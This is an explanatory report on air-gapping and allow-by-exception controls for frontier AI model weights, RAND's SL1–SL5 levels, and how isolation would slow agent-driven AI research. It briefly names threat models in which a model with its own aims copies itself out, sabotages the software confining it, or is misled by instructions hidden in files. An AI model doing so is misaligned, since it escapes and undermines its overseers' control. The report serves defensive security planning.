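# Air gaps, allow-by-exception rules and the pace of automated AI research

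## What are air gapping and allow-by-exception, and what are they meant to stop?

Air gapping means running a computer network with no connection to any outside network. An allow-by-exception rule forbids everything in a class, such as network connections or programs, except what somebody has explicitly approved. Governments use air gaps for secret and top-secret networks, and the US government's security requirements for ordinary cloud services include versions of the allow-by-exception rule. Since 2024, security specialists have proposed applying unusually strict versions of both to the most capable AI models, mainly to prevent anyone from stealing the files that make up a model.

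The proposal fits poorly with how companies build AI. Researchers constantly download outside software and data and change their code. They also hand more and more of their experiments to agents, AI models that carry out multi-step work with tools such as a code editor or a browser. How compatible the proposal is with this work depends on the details, starting with what a thief would want to steal.

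### Weights, and why copying them is enough

A trained AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. The weights are stored in files, which for the leading models take up terabytes, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024). The report also gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Newer models have since exceeded both figures.

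A rival who wants to build an equivalent model has to assemble the chips, the training data and the accumulated algorithmic improvements. A thief who has copied the weights needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights themselves. RAND estimated that running the model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Copying the weights therefore transfers nearly everything the developer paid for. The thief can also run the model without the developer's monitoring or restrictions, and the developer cannot take it back. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irreversibly.

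Security specialists call the unauthorised removal of protected data exfiltration. Model weights are comparatively easy to defend against it because they are bulky and most people who use a model never need to read the underlying files. The architecture is much smaller, and an engineer can memorise it. Research ideas are harder still to contain. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, published in July 2026, describes them as scattered across source code, documents, messages and people's heads, so that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give one away. A barrier around a network protects such secrets far less than it protects a multi-terabyte file of weights.

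### RAND's five security levels

The 2024 report also introduced the SL1 to SL5 scale that most later discussion uses. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways of getting at weights. They asked the experts how feasible each one was for five classes of attacker, labeled OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"). The report defines each security level by the class of attacker it should withstand, and each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

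| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals making opportunistic attempts | Individual professional hackers; capable groups making a moderate effort |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies that can mount over 100 such operations a year |
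| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first |

Up to SL3, the weights can stay on a connected network, behind progressively narrower interfaces. At SL4, RAND calls for the machines holding them to be physically isolated from the outside world, except for a few defined connections. Hardware limits how fast data can leave over those connections, and the suggested limit is a combined total of 5 percent of the size of the weights per year. Every connection must also pass through simple, specialised equipment that cannot run arbitrary code.

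SL5 removes even those connections, except where the company is serving the model to users. The weights are kept on what the report calls a completely isolated network, and RAND expected all training and some or all research to move there too. Several people must review and approve anything taken out, including disks and paper, and the total may not exceed 50 gigabytes a month. For serving users, RAND proposed sealed hardware modules that would hold the weights and answer requests but be unable to output the weights. It knew of no existing device that did this. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* addresses the same problem for a whole facility.

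These upper levels rest on expert judgement. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed on SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were already enough against any attacker, while others claimed that no system could ever be a serious obstacle to OC5. RAND presented its lists as a guide for calibration and said that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt so far to turn the top level into requirements. It is a preliminary draft by a non-profit task force whose members include security engineers from AI companies. The draft places the development, training and internal use of protected models on one air-gapped network, with a stricter enclosure inside it for the machines that handle the weights.

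### Air gap, firewall and data diode

People sometimes use "isolated" for any network that is hard to reach, which blurs three quite different arrangements.

A firewall is a device on a live connection that filters traffic according to a list of rules. *SC-07 Boundary Protection*, which Open Security Architecture reproduces from the US standards body NIST, groups firewalls with routers and gateways as "managed interfaces", meaning connections that somebody controls. If a research cluster's firewall permits traffic only to a single code repository and a team needs a dataset from another site, an administrator can add a line to the rules to allow the download. An intruder who has taken over the administrator's account can add a line the same way, and one who finds a flaw in the firewall's software may be able to get traffic through without changing the rules.

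An air gap has no rules to edit because there is no connection. To open a route, someone has to lay a cable, fit a radio or carry a storage device in or out. As Thiergart and colleagues use the term, it refers only to separation from outside networks, so a network that spans several buildings can still count as air-gapped if every link runs between its own sites.

A data diode falls between an air gap and allow-by-exception rules. It is a hardware device that passes data in one direction only, typically because one side has a transmitter and the other has only a receiver. A network with a diode attached is not strictly air-gapped, because a physical link exists. A diode pointing inward can deliver software to a protected network without giving the weights a way out, but it also lets in any malicious code in that software. A diode pointing outward can carry activity logs to a separate monitoring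 system, where an intruder on the protected network can no longer alter them. RAND suggests this second use at SL4.

Air gaps have a long record of failure, mostly involving people and USB sticks. RAND cites a report by the security company ESET that identified 17 families of malicious software built to cross air gaps by USB device over 15 years, all with suspected links to states. Almost half could run automatically when someone plugged the device in. A 2019 press report alleged that a mechanic carried the infected device inside during the Stuxnet operation against Iran's nuclear programme. Ordinary mistakes can also breach an air gap. Many classified networks run automatic tests to see whether anything inside can reach the internet, and one expert told RAND that unintended communication occurred about 300 times a year.

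RAND also describes a subtler method, in which an attacker breaks an important service on the isolated network and waits for someone under pressure to connect a debugging device to it. Its SL5 rules therefore forbid such a connection even when a critical system is down. Few companies would find that rule easy to follow during an expensive training run.

An air gap makes theft slow and physical. An attacker has to get malicious software in, get it to run, and then bring terabytes of model weights back out. Researchers have shown that malicious software can signal across an air gap by turning a computer's speakers into an ultrasound transmitter or its internal cables into a radio antenna. These channels carry very little data, so many experts consider them useless for moving a full set of weights. They could still leak an encryption key, which is tiny and may unlock a copy of the weights held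 somewhere less secure.

### The two allow-by-exception rules

"Allow by exception" refers to two separate rules in NIST's Special Publication 800-53, the catalogue of security controls used for US government systems. The first, SC-7(5), governs network traffic. FedRAMP, the US programme that clears cloud services for federal use, gives the text in *System and Communications Protection (SC)*: an organisation must "deny network communications traffic by default" and permit it only by exception. A related rule on outside telecommunications services, SC-7(4), requires the organisation to record the business need for each exception and how long the need will last, and to remove exceptions that are no longer justified. FedRAMP includes both SC-7(5) and SC-7(4) in its middle and upper tiers of requirements, so neither is unusual.

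The second rule, CM-7(5), requires an organisation to list the software it has authorised, block everything else from running, and review the list at set intervals. A machine can enforce the block by checking each program's digital signature or cryptographic fingerprint when the system starts up or just before the program runs.

A small example separates the two. A researcher wants to use a new charting package on a server.

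- If only the traffic rule is in force, the server cannot reach the website that hosts the package, and the download fails. A colleague who brings the package over on a disk can install it, and it will run.
- If only the program rule is in force, the download succeeds and the file lands on the server. The server then refuses to run it, because nobody has approved it.

The two rules also block different routes to theft. An intruder could use an approved file-copying tool to send weights to an unknown address. The program rule would allow the tool to run, so the traffic rule would have to block the connection. Malicious code on a USB stick doesn't enter through the network, so only the program rule can block it on the way in.

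The program rule's effectiveness also depends on how specific the list of approved software is. Approving a general-purpose tool such as the Python interpreter, which runs any script it is given, would let a great deal of unapproved code run under an approved name. The NIST discussion that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce allows organisations to track individual scripts, modules and libraries, which closes this gap but lengthens the list that someone must review. RAND, which asks for a strict list of this kind from SL4 upwards, expected popular machine-learning platforms to fail a strict review because they rely on so much other software. It thought that securing them or building a replacement in-house would take a very significant effort.

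An air gap in effect applies the traffic rule at the outer boundary with no exceptions, and removes the wiring so that no one can add any. The program rule is still necessary inside the air gap because software and data have to enter somehow for research to continue, and whatever enters can do harm only if it runs or if an AI model takes it as input.

### The attacker at the top of the scale

The case for such severe measures rests on the assumed opponent. Thiergart and colleagues describe an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. They can also draw on a state's infrastructure and the access it has built up over decades. RAND notes that the US Department of Defense set aside at least $3.7 billion for all its cyber operations in 2020. A single SL5-level operation could use roughly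 a quarter of that.

A state might spend so much because of what the model could do. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company close to fully automating its own AI research, whose models are worth more for helping to build the next generation than for serving customers. The same attacker might prefer to slow such a company down by planting corrupted training data or sabotaging experiments. The draft also counts the models among the possible threats, since a model that has developed its own aims might try to copy itself out. It treats this as a form of insider threat and relies for now on defences against states that would also help here, leaving specific measures to later versions.

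Most corporate security relies heavily on detection. Software flags unusual activity, an analyst investigates, and a team cuts the intruder off. That works if the company detects the intrusion before the harm is done, or can undo the harm afterwards. Neither is a safe assumption here. RAND reports that most intrusions by advanced, persistent attackers last for years before anyone finds them. If the intruder has stolen a model's weights by then, the thief still has the model after the company discovers the theft. The national security experts RAND consulted also said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so the known cases probably understate what such attackers can do.

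A state can also attack the firewall or monitoring system itself, using a stock of zero-days, which are flaws that a product's maker does not yet know about. Even OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, had 21 publicly reported high-severity flaws in nine years. Finding zero-days is expensive, but a state that already holds one can use it at little cost. From SL4 upwards, RAND therefore does not trust software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, and wants the important guarantees built into special-purpose hardware.

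This reasoning pushes designers towards physical limits. A missing cable carries no data, whether or not anyone has noticed the intruder. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware in the enclosure around the weights to limit the outgoing data rate so tightly that theft fails "even if attempts go undetected". They also keep the monitoring, but the hardware limit should hold even when the monitoring has failed.

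Physical limits on a network don't stop an attacker with a billion dollars from bribing an engineer, placing a candidate in the hiring pipeline or tampering with chips before delivery. RAND warns that strength against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another. Its SL5 list therefore also includes armed guards, a ban on anyone working alone with the system, and eight independent layers of defence. The experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that they expected to seriously harm a company's productivity, collaboration and culture. Their estimates of how necessary these measures were, and how much harm they would do, varied widely.

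## What does automated AI research need that isolation restricts?

How much a company would slow down under isolation depends on what its researchers and agents do all day. At present they do most of this work on internet-connected machines, where they can write code and run it seconds later.

### One idea, from paper to product

Suppose a researcher at a connected laboratory suspects that changing the order of a model's training data will make it better at mathematics. An agent searches the web, summarises a dozen recent papers and copies code that one of the research groups has posted. It downloads the several open-source packages that the code needs, along with their dependencies. It then edits the company's training code, runs it, reads the error message and tries again, perhaps dozens of times in an hour.

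Once the code works, the agent starts 200 small training runs with different settings and stops the ones that go badly. The others produce checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training. The researcher opens one in a notebook, a program that runs each line of code as soon as she enters it, and spends an afternoon finding out whether the model has learned any mathematics or just memorised the answers. If the result holds up, the team adds the change to the next large training run, which may occupy thousands of chips for weeks. The company then puts the finished model on servers for its customers and its own agents.

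Thiergart and colleagues would move this work onto an air-gapped network called the SL5 Network. Systems that handle the weights of covered models (those the company has designated as needing SL5 protection) would sit inside it in stricter enclosures called Weight Enclaves, each confined to a single building. The table shows what each step would lose, with NIST's code for the relevant control.

| Step | What a connected laboratory relies on | Control | What changes |
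|---|---|---|---|
| Reading papers | Live web search | SC-7, AC-4 | No outside connection; papers wait in a separate staging area until they pass screening |
| Installing packages | Direct downloads from public code sites | SC-7, AC-4, CM-7(5) | Packages wait for screening too; those bound for an enclave also need testing and signing |
| Editing and running code | Running a change seconds after writing it | CM-7(5) | Still possible outside the enclaves, in confined environments |
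| Launching many experiments | Agents that start jobs without asking | CM-7(5), SI-7(15) | Still possible outside; experiments on covered weights run in an enclave, where the chips refuse unsigned code |
| Inspecting checkpoints | A notebook with direct access to the weights | CM-7(5), SC-7(10), SC-7(21) | No interactive coding in an enclave; a hardware cap on outgoing data stops anyone copying the weights to another machine |
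| Training at scale | Fast links between chips, sometimes between sites; live debugging | SC-8(1), SC-7(21), CM-7(5) | Encrypted chip links; no network link between enclaves; only signed code |
| Serving the model | Free flow of answers to customers and agents | SC-7, SC-7(10) | No public access; answers to internal users count against the cap |

Without internet access, an agent can't download packages as it needs them. It often learns that it needs one only when its code fails, so nobody can bring in everything beforehand. Thiergart and colleagues also want the company to screen anything that a model might take as input, including images and configuration files, because a file that looks harmless to a person may contain instructions aimed at the agent. They concede that the best available detectors are not good enough against a sophisticated attacker. People then review some or all of the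 files that the detectors hold back, and the agent has to work without them in the meantime.

An air-gapped research team would need a replacement for Slack, which normally runs on its maker's servers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, measures how much of its research Claude does partly by going through Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The isolated team would also have to leave the secure rooms to make a video call, since the draft bans cameras and microphones there.

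Isolation restricts ordinary coding less. Thiergart and colleagues allow unreviewed code to run outside the enclaves in confined environments, which are physical or virtual machines with limited privileges. They wrote this exception with agents' experiments in mind. The 200 small runs could go ahead in these environments, and the researcher could open their checkpoints in a notebook if the company had not designated such small models as covered.

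Isolation becomes a serious obstacle when the work needs the large model's weights. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the computing cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, testing one environment setting at a time, until it found the obscure debugging flag causing the crashes. It then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates it would normally take two to three days.

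If those jobs had been training a covered model, they would have run in a Weight Enclave, where the ban on interactive coding would probably have ruled out Claude's session. Claude could have used diagnostic tools that the company had approved in advance, or submitted each new test for approval. With 20 tests and an hour's wait for each approval, the two hours would have become nearly a day.

### How much of the work agents already do

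Such delays matter more as agents take over more of the work. The leading companies now publish figures on how much of the work agents do, and nearly all of these figures are self-reported.

Anthropic states that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. That figure leaves out many throwaway scripts and experiments. The company's leaders have put the share at 90 percent or more with those included. The figure for merged code is more relevant to isolation, because experimental scripts could mostly run unreviewed in confined environments, while the parts of the shared codebase that train and run covered models would need testing and signing.

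Such percentages depend heavily on what one counts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier claimed that models were already writing 90 percent of the code on many of the company's teams. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research estimated that only a minority of teams had reached that level, and that the company-wide average for merged code was closer to 50 percent. Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

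In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's report on a September post by the company. Anthropic rated Claude as "leading" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured.

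Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes another Anthropic study, which compared the working hours of agents and human staff. Agents' hours overtook those of staff in March 2026. By August, the agents that employees direct interactively were working six times as many hours as the employees. Yet agents spent around 80 percent of their session time waiting for a person to give instructions or feedback, make a decision or approve something. An extra approval might therefore add little delay today if it fell within an existing wait. But it would take up the time of people who are already too busy to keep up with their agents.

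OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. The company's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

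OpenAI's research staff log 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). In June, agents were still contributing less work than people. By mid-August, the median researcher who used coding agents was consuming more than $600 of model output a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the heaviest tenth were consuming more than $7,000. A growing number of researchers were running four or more agents at once.

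Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported in November that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). Isolation would restrict agents in work they do well, because the training runs most worth checking would be inside the Weight Enclaves, where agents would have the least freedom. Some checks need only a log of the run, which is small enough to send out, but fixing any problems they find would usually require access to the run itself.

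In the same month, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff and estimated that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives the range of uncertainty as 1.3 to 3 times and adds that METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. Anthropic's researchers still used the models mainly as assistants.

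METR's estimate of a doubling is the best available, but outsiders cannot check it properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful. In informal Slack polls, some employees gave far higher figures, saying the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Even a doubling is a large effect for a security measure to put at risk.

### Three meanings of "high-bandwidth"

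People who call AI research "high-bandwidth" may mean the traffic between chips, the traffic across a protected boundary, or the rate at which new code appears. These differ enormously in scale, and a different control applies to each.

Traffic between chips is by far the largest flow of data. During training, thousands of chips work on one model and continually exchange intermediate results. Nvidia rates the links of its Blackwell generation at 1.8 terabytes per second for each chip, fast enough to move a multi-terabyte set of weights in a few seconds. Isolation barely affects this traffic as long as all the chips are in one enclave. Thiergart and colleagues set no limit on its speed and ask only that the chips encrypt it. Chip makers have to design encryption into the hardware, so companies need to request it years in advance. Isolation becomes an obstacle when a company wants to train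 one model across several buildings, because the draft forbids network links between enclaves.

Traffic out of the protected area is tiny by comparison. RAND's SL5 limit of 50 gigabytes a month averages about 19 kilobytes per second, roughly 100 million times less than one Blackwell chip's links can carry. Thiergart and colleagues would base their cap on data leaving a Weight Enclave on the model's size and how long a theft should take, but they give no figure and list the exact threshold as an open question.

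Automated research makes this cap matter much more, because a covered model runs inside the enclave while the tools it uses as an agent are outside, so every command it issues has to cross the boundary. If 30,000 such agents shared RAND's allowance, each could send out about one short word every ten seconds. A company with very large weights could accept a much higher cap, but it would still have to ration outgoing data, which a connected laboratory hardly has to consider.

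The cap doesn't apply to incoming data, so a company could in principle bring in a dataset of many terabytes. The speed of the transfer would depend mostly on the screening.

An experiment script may take up only a few kilobytes, which any network can carry, but if it has to run next to the weights, the company must test and sign it first. The number of approvals a day therefore matters more than the amount of data. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published how many separate programs its agents write, but Anthropic's monitoring system analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026. If only one decision in a thousand had produced a new program, that would have been more than 30,000 programs a day.

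The same surge is visible outside the AI companies. Anthropic notes that GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software projects, received about a billion commits (saved sets of code changes) in all of 2025. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week.

Anthropic already runs every action its agents propose through an automated monitor, usually within seconds, and in August the monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, Mint reports. A second system reviews activity afterwards and passes about 50 cases a week to people. This shows that automated checks can keep up with a very large number of agents. But the monitor lets an action through unless it finds something wrong, so an attack that nobody recognises would get past it. An allow-by-exception rule is different because it blocks every program until somebody has approved it.

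Faster equipment would relieve only some of these limits. A company that keeps all its chips in one building may move data between them easily and still have thousands of scripts waiting for signatures. If it could approve code instantly, its agents would still have to share the outgoing connection.

### Why the need for protection and its cost rise together

Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company close to fully automating its research, and such a company would find their standard hardest to work under.

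Once agents do most of the research, anyone who steals the weights gets a model that can do that research as well as a product. With enough computing power, the thief could run thousands of copies to develop the next generation of models.

A company whose research depends on people could keep its best model isolated and use it only for training and testing. If the model is doing the research, the company needs it constantly, connected to code editors, data and other machines. More of the code the company runs will also be code that no person has read.

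Delays also matter more as the work around them gets faster. Suppose approvals take one hour of a ten-hour project. If agents do the other nine hours ten times as fast, the whole project takes 1.9 hours, and approvals account for more than half of it. The parts of a process that do not speed up come to limit the whole, an effect computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck for this reason, on a network that is not air-gapped.

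Automation could plausibly also reduce the work that isolation requires. Agents can take on tedious work that people put off for years. In April 2026, Claude delivered more than 800 fixes for one class of software errors at Anthropic, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. When RAND warned in 2024 that securing or replacing the standard machine-learning platforms would take a very significant effort, it could not assume help on that scale. Agents could remove unnecessary packages, rewrite others to make them easier to check, and prepare the tests that reviewers need.

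Having AI models write the software for a Weight Enclave could remove some of the burden, but probably not soon enough to rely on. That software would include inference code, and OpenAI's agents still fail three-quarters of the complex tasks of that kind. The models would also be writing the software that confines them, and Thiergart and colleagues list sabotage by a model among the threats. People who are already short of time would have to check that work with particular care.

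The task force behind the standard wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, so the model could arrive before the facilities to protect it. Waiting also means losing more progress during the changeover. If METR's central estimate is right, Anthropic would now lose as much progress from a one-month halt in research as it would have lost from a two-month halt a year earlier.

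## How much has isolation slowed software work where it is already used?

Defence departments, intelligence agencies and space agencies have long written software for isolated networks, so their experience could show how much isolation slows the work. US defence software development is slow, but most of the published figures measure how long officials take to approve a system, and connected systems go through the same approval. The accounts of isolation itself come from individual engineers and contain hardly any numbers.

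### Approval times and release intervals in US defence

Before a US federal agency can use a software system, a senior official must formally accept its security risks by signing an Authorization to Operate. Many parts of the Department of Defense consider this authorization the longest step in developing and deploying software, according to the *Continuous Authorization Implementation Guide* from the department's chief information officer.

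Estimates of how long accreditation takes vary. Lieutenant General William Bender, then the Air Force's chief information officer, said it could take 18 months to two years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites a cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 federal projects, where the process took up to 36 months.

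None of these is an official statistic. Carroll searched public and internal government repositories for benchmarks and found none for the whole process or for its stages. The starting point also varies, because programme managers count from the award of the contract, while the approving officials count from the day they receive a complete application.

Much of the delay has little to do with isolation. Carroll found that newcomers often spend months identifying an official with the right authority, getting access to document portals and learning what that official wants to see. More than half the projects in the firm's survey lost time waiting for credentials or portal access. US intelligence agencies handle some of the most secret data, yet they can approve systems faster than the military because they have a single process, flatter organisations and shared IT services. This suggests that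 isolation does not cause most of the delay.

In June 2021, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, counted 36 weapon programmes that said they used Agile methods, which rely on small, frequent releases. Only six delivered software to users in less than three months. Breaking Defense's *DoD programs aren’t delivering software frequently enough* (2022) reports that only six of the 39 programmes in a later review managed three months or less. Industry guidance recommends a release every two to six weeks. FedScoop's *DOD still lags in delivering software for weapons systems* reports that defence officials said six months to a year suited them better because of safety and security requirements. However, those requirements cover far more than a disconnected network.

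The Defense Innovation Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed six programmes, including a fighter jet and a naval radar, and concluded in *SWAP Program Visits* (2019) that software was reaching the field 2 to 10 times slower than it could. The board called its observations preliminary and blamed outdated requirements, testing rules and a lack of trust in software, so the figure does not measure the slowdown from secure development. In its latest audit, *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), GAO puts the average time to deliver a major weapon capability at over 12 years and points to immature technology and rigid, linear development. An AI company would not acquire these problems by moving behind an air gap.

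The evidence on delayed fixes is anecdotal but more worrying. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that faulty software had led to civilian deaths while fixes for known problems waited for authorisation. Amazon Web Services builds the same cloud services for commercial, secret and top-secret customers, and one of its employees told Carroll that slow approvals can keep more secure designs out of the government versions. An isolated network can therefore run older and less secure software than the connected one it is meant to improve on.

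### What continuous authorisation changed

An ordinary authorisation covers a system as it stood on a particular day, so a significant update may have to wait for a new authorisation. Under continuous authorisation, officials approve the pipeline, which is the set of tools and checks a team uses to build, test and release its software. The team can then release each new version that passes those checks without seeking approval again.

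The Air Force software unit Kessel Run received the first such authorisation in April 2018. Its first two applications ran on SIPRNet, the US military's network for secret information, which is separate from the public internet. According to Rise8's *History*, the team could release updates hours apart. This is the strongest evidence here that a team can release software frequently on an isolated network, but Rise8 was founded by Bryon Kroger, who led the Kessel Run team. Ward (2019) reports in *Vignette 5* that the unit also fielded an accredited development platform on the same network in less than 130 days.

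Other results are also impressive and self-reported. A co-founder of Kessel Run writes in DefenseScoop's *Rapid software delivery is possible inside DoW* that the unit took five applications from concept to use in an average of 124 days and cut target development timelines by 85 percent. The Space Force's first software factory (a team with a shared set of development tools) averaged 64 days for eight applications. According to a talk hosted by IT Revolution, continuous risk management cut the time to a first usable product from more than 450 days to under 90. People with a stake in these programmes chose the examples. The DoD CIO says the department is collecting data on the factories' costs and productivity to guide future investment.

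Continuous authorisation speeds up updates but does not make the first approval easier to get, as Carroll points out. A pre-approved platform can meet more than 80 percent of the required security controls for software designed to run on it, but somebody has to build that platform and get it authorised. An AI company would face the same large amount of work at the start.

The comparison with AI research is also limited, because a pipeline that works well for Kessel Run's releases could be far too slow for an AI agent's changes. Kessel Run was releasing finished versions of applications every few hours. An AI agent may change a script and run it again within seconds, and most of the versions it writes are never meant for release.

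### Day-to-day work without the internet

An engineer who helped build a computing platform for scientists at India's space agency, ISRO, describes the everyday difficulties of isolation in *What Air-Gapped Systems Taught Me About Software Supply-Chain Trust*. The team collected source code, packages and documentation on one internet-connected machine, then transferred them to a partly air-gapped environment. Most of the Python libraries installed normally, but GDAL, a library for working with maps and satellite images, caused problems because it depends on several layers of other compiled software. An installation could appear to work until a program needed a missing file.

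The engineer recalls spending a surprising amount of time tracing such faults instead of writing application code. To limit them, the team locked its Python version early and built everything around it. That would be harder for AI researchers, who often want packages that have just been released. The engineer says iteration was slower but gives no figures, and does not think the air gap necessarily made development harder, since it exposed weaknesses that a connected team would have accepted without noticing.

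Organisations have also begun running large language models behind air gaps. Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) recommend this for national defence, research laboratories and critical infrastructure in *Securing Intelligence*, a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory. They point to the leak of Samsung's source code through ChatGPT and to cloud providers' access to everything their customers type. Their concern is control of sensitive data, which helps explain why an organisation might accept the inconvenience of an air gap, but not how much inconvenience it causes.

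Isolation breaks software in fairly predictable ways. Calls to commercial models, downloads from public model libraries and usage reports to a product's maker all fail, according to *The Complete Guide to Air-Gapped LLM Deployment* by the vendor Shakudo. Such functions need a local replacement or a manual transfer. Isolation does not fix the models' other weaknesses. The preprint *Design and Evaluation of a Secure Air-Gapped LLM-Based Intelligence Analysis Framework* lists invented answers and the difficulty of auditing a model's work among the obstacles to using one in such settings.

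These projects mostly bring in finished models and use them, which is much easier than developing models. US national laboratories have both air-gapped networks and large computing clusters, but they may have less experience of training models behind an air gap than their reputation suggests. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* reports that classified nuclear weapons systems stay on closed networks, while AI training pipelines and scientific modelling clusters often operate in less restricted spaces.

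### Do better AI tools raise the cost or lower it?

The estimates for AI companies are based on judgement. RAND's experts disagreed widely about the harm to productivity, and they could not have observed any company working under the full SL5 measures.

AI tools may have increased how much isolation slows programmers. A programmer who moved to an isolated network ten years ago lost web searches and easy downloads. One who moves today may also lose an assistant that writes most of the code, and that loss would grow as assistants improve.

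Unlike a defence contractor, an AI company can run its own models inside the gap. Its researchers could have the newest model there before any customer does. How far this helps depends on the share *s* of the extra speed from AI tools that survives inside. If the tools make a connected team *A* times as fast as it would be without them, the isolated team works at 1 + *s*(*A* − 1) times the speed of a team without AI. Compared with the connected team, it loses a fraction (1 − *s*)(1 − 1/*A*) of its speed. The table leaves out every other drawback of isolation.

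| Speed of a connected team with AI tools | Speed lost if none of the gain survives | If half survives | If 90 percent survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| 5 times | 80% | 40% | 8% |
| 10 times | 90% | 45% | 9% |

Better tools increase the loss in every column. But if a company can keep 90 percent of the benefit, the loss never exceeds 10 percent, however good the tools become. The disagreement is therefore mainly about *s*, which nobody has measured.

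*s* might not be close to 1, for several reasons. The company needs enough chips inside the isolated network to serve its own staff and agents, and those chips can't serve customers at the same time. Researchers may rely on a code editor or experiment tracker from another firm, which would have to agree to install and maintain a version on that network. Each such product adds a negotiation and a set of updates for the company to manage. An agent without live web search will also miss some information, even if it runs on the same model.

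AI could still reduce some of the older delays, such as those from tracing a missing file through several layers of software or preparing documents for a security review. AI Tinkerers' *LLUCE.ai* (2026) reports that the US Defense Information Systems Agency tested an air-gapped language model for sorting through large approval packages, and that it sped up the work significantly. This claim comes from the model's developers and concerns a pilot, but the use is plausible.

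An isolated laboratory could therefore become faster every year and still fall further behind a connected rival, and companies will probably care more about falling behind than about their own improvement. The offer of in-house models seems strong for ordinary coding and analysis but weaker for work next to the protected weights, where the proposed rules restrict what an agent may run even if the model is available.

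### Which costs carry over to AI research

Delays in importing software would be almost the same for AI research, and could well be worse. The ISRO team supported scientific tools that it could leave largely unchanged. AI researchers change their tools more often, and agents may discover missing packages at any hour and in several experiments at once. A large local library of approved packages would avoid many of these delays, but not those for new or obscure packages.

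An AI company that isolated its network would also lose remote work on it, since anyone who needed the network would have to go to a building connected to it. The company could open secure offices closer to where people live, but it would have to guard each one. The defence figures do not separate this slowdown from the rest, so its size is a guess.

Hiring is slower too. One programme told GAO that it takes eight months to a year to recruit someone from outside government, get them a security clearance and teach them enough to contribute. Some of that time is ordinary training, and many programmes' hiring problems came from a government-wide squeeze on staff. A private company might vet people faster, though any shortcuts would help a state trying to place a spy. Even eight months is a long delay in AI, where the leading model may change twice in that time.

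AI companies need not inherit most of the military's approval bureaucracy. A company can have one security team, publish its requirements internally and accept the same evidence for every project. It doesn't have to persuade the Army to recognise an Air Force approval, or meet weapon requirements written five years earlier. This advantage would shrink if a government took over accrediting AI companies' networks.

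AI companies could only partly adopt a common workaround in defence. Carroll describes a contractor developing and testing software on an unclassified replica that lacks the secret data, then moving the code to the classified system. An AI company could do the same with a small model that it doesn't mind losing. But some faults and abilities appear only in the large model, and studying those requires access to the weights the company is trying to protect.

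### What a proper measurement would compare

No one appears to have made a controlled measurement of an AI laboratory working under isolation. The simplest comparison would give two similar teams the same research problems, with one team on a connected network and the other behind an air gap with the company's own models. It would record how long each team took to reach a reliable result, how many experiments it ran and how long its chips stood idle. The teams would then swap, in case one was simply better than the other. The trial would have to last months, because people are slowest just after losing their usual tools.

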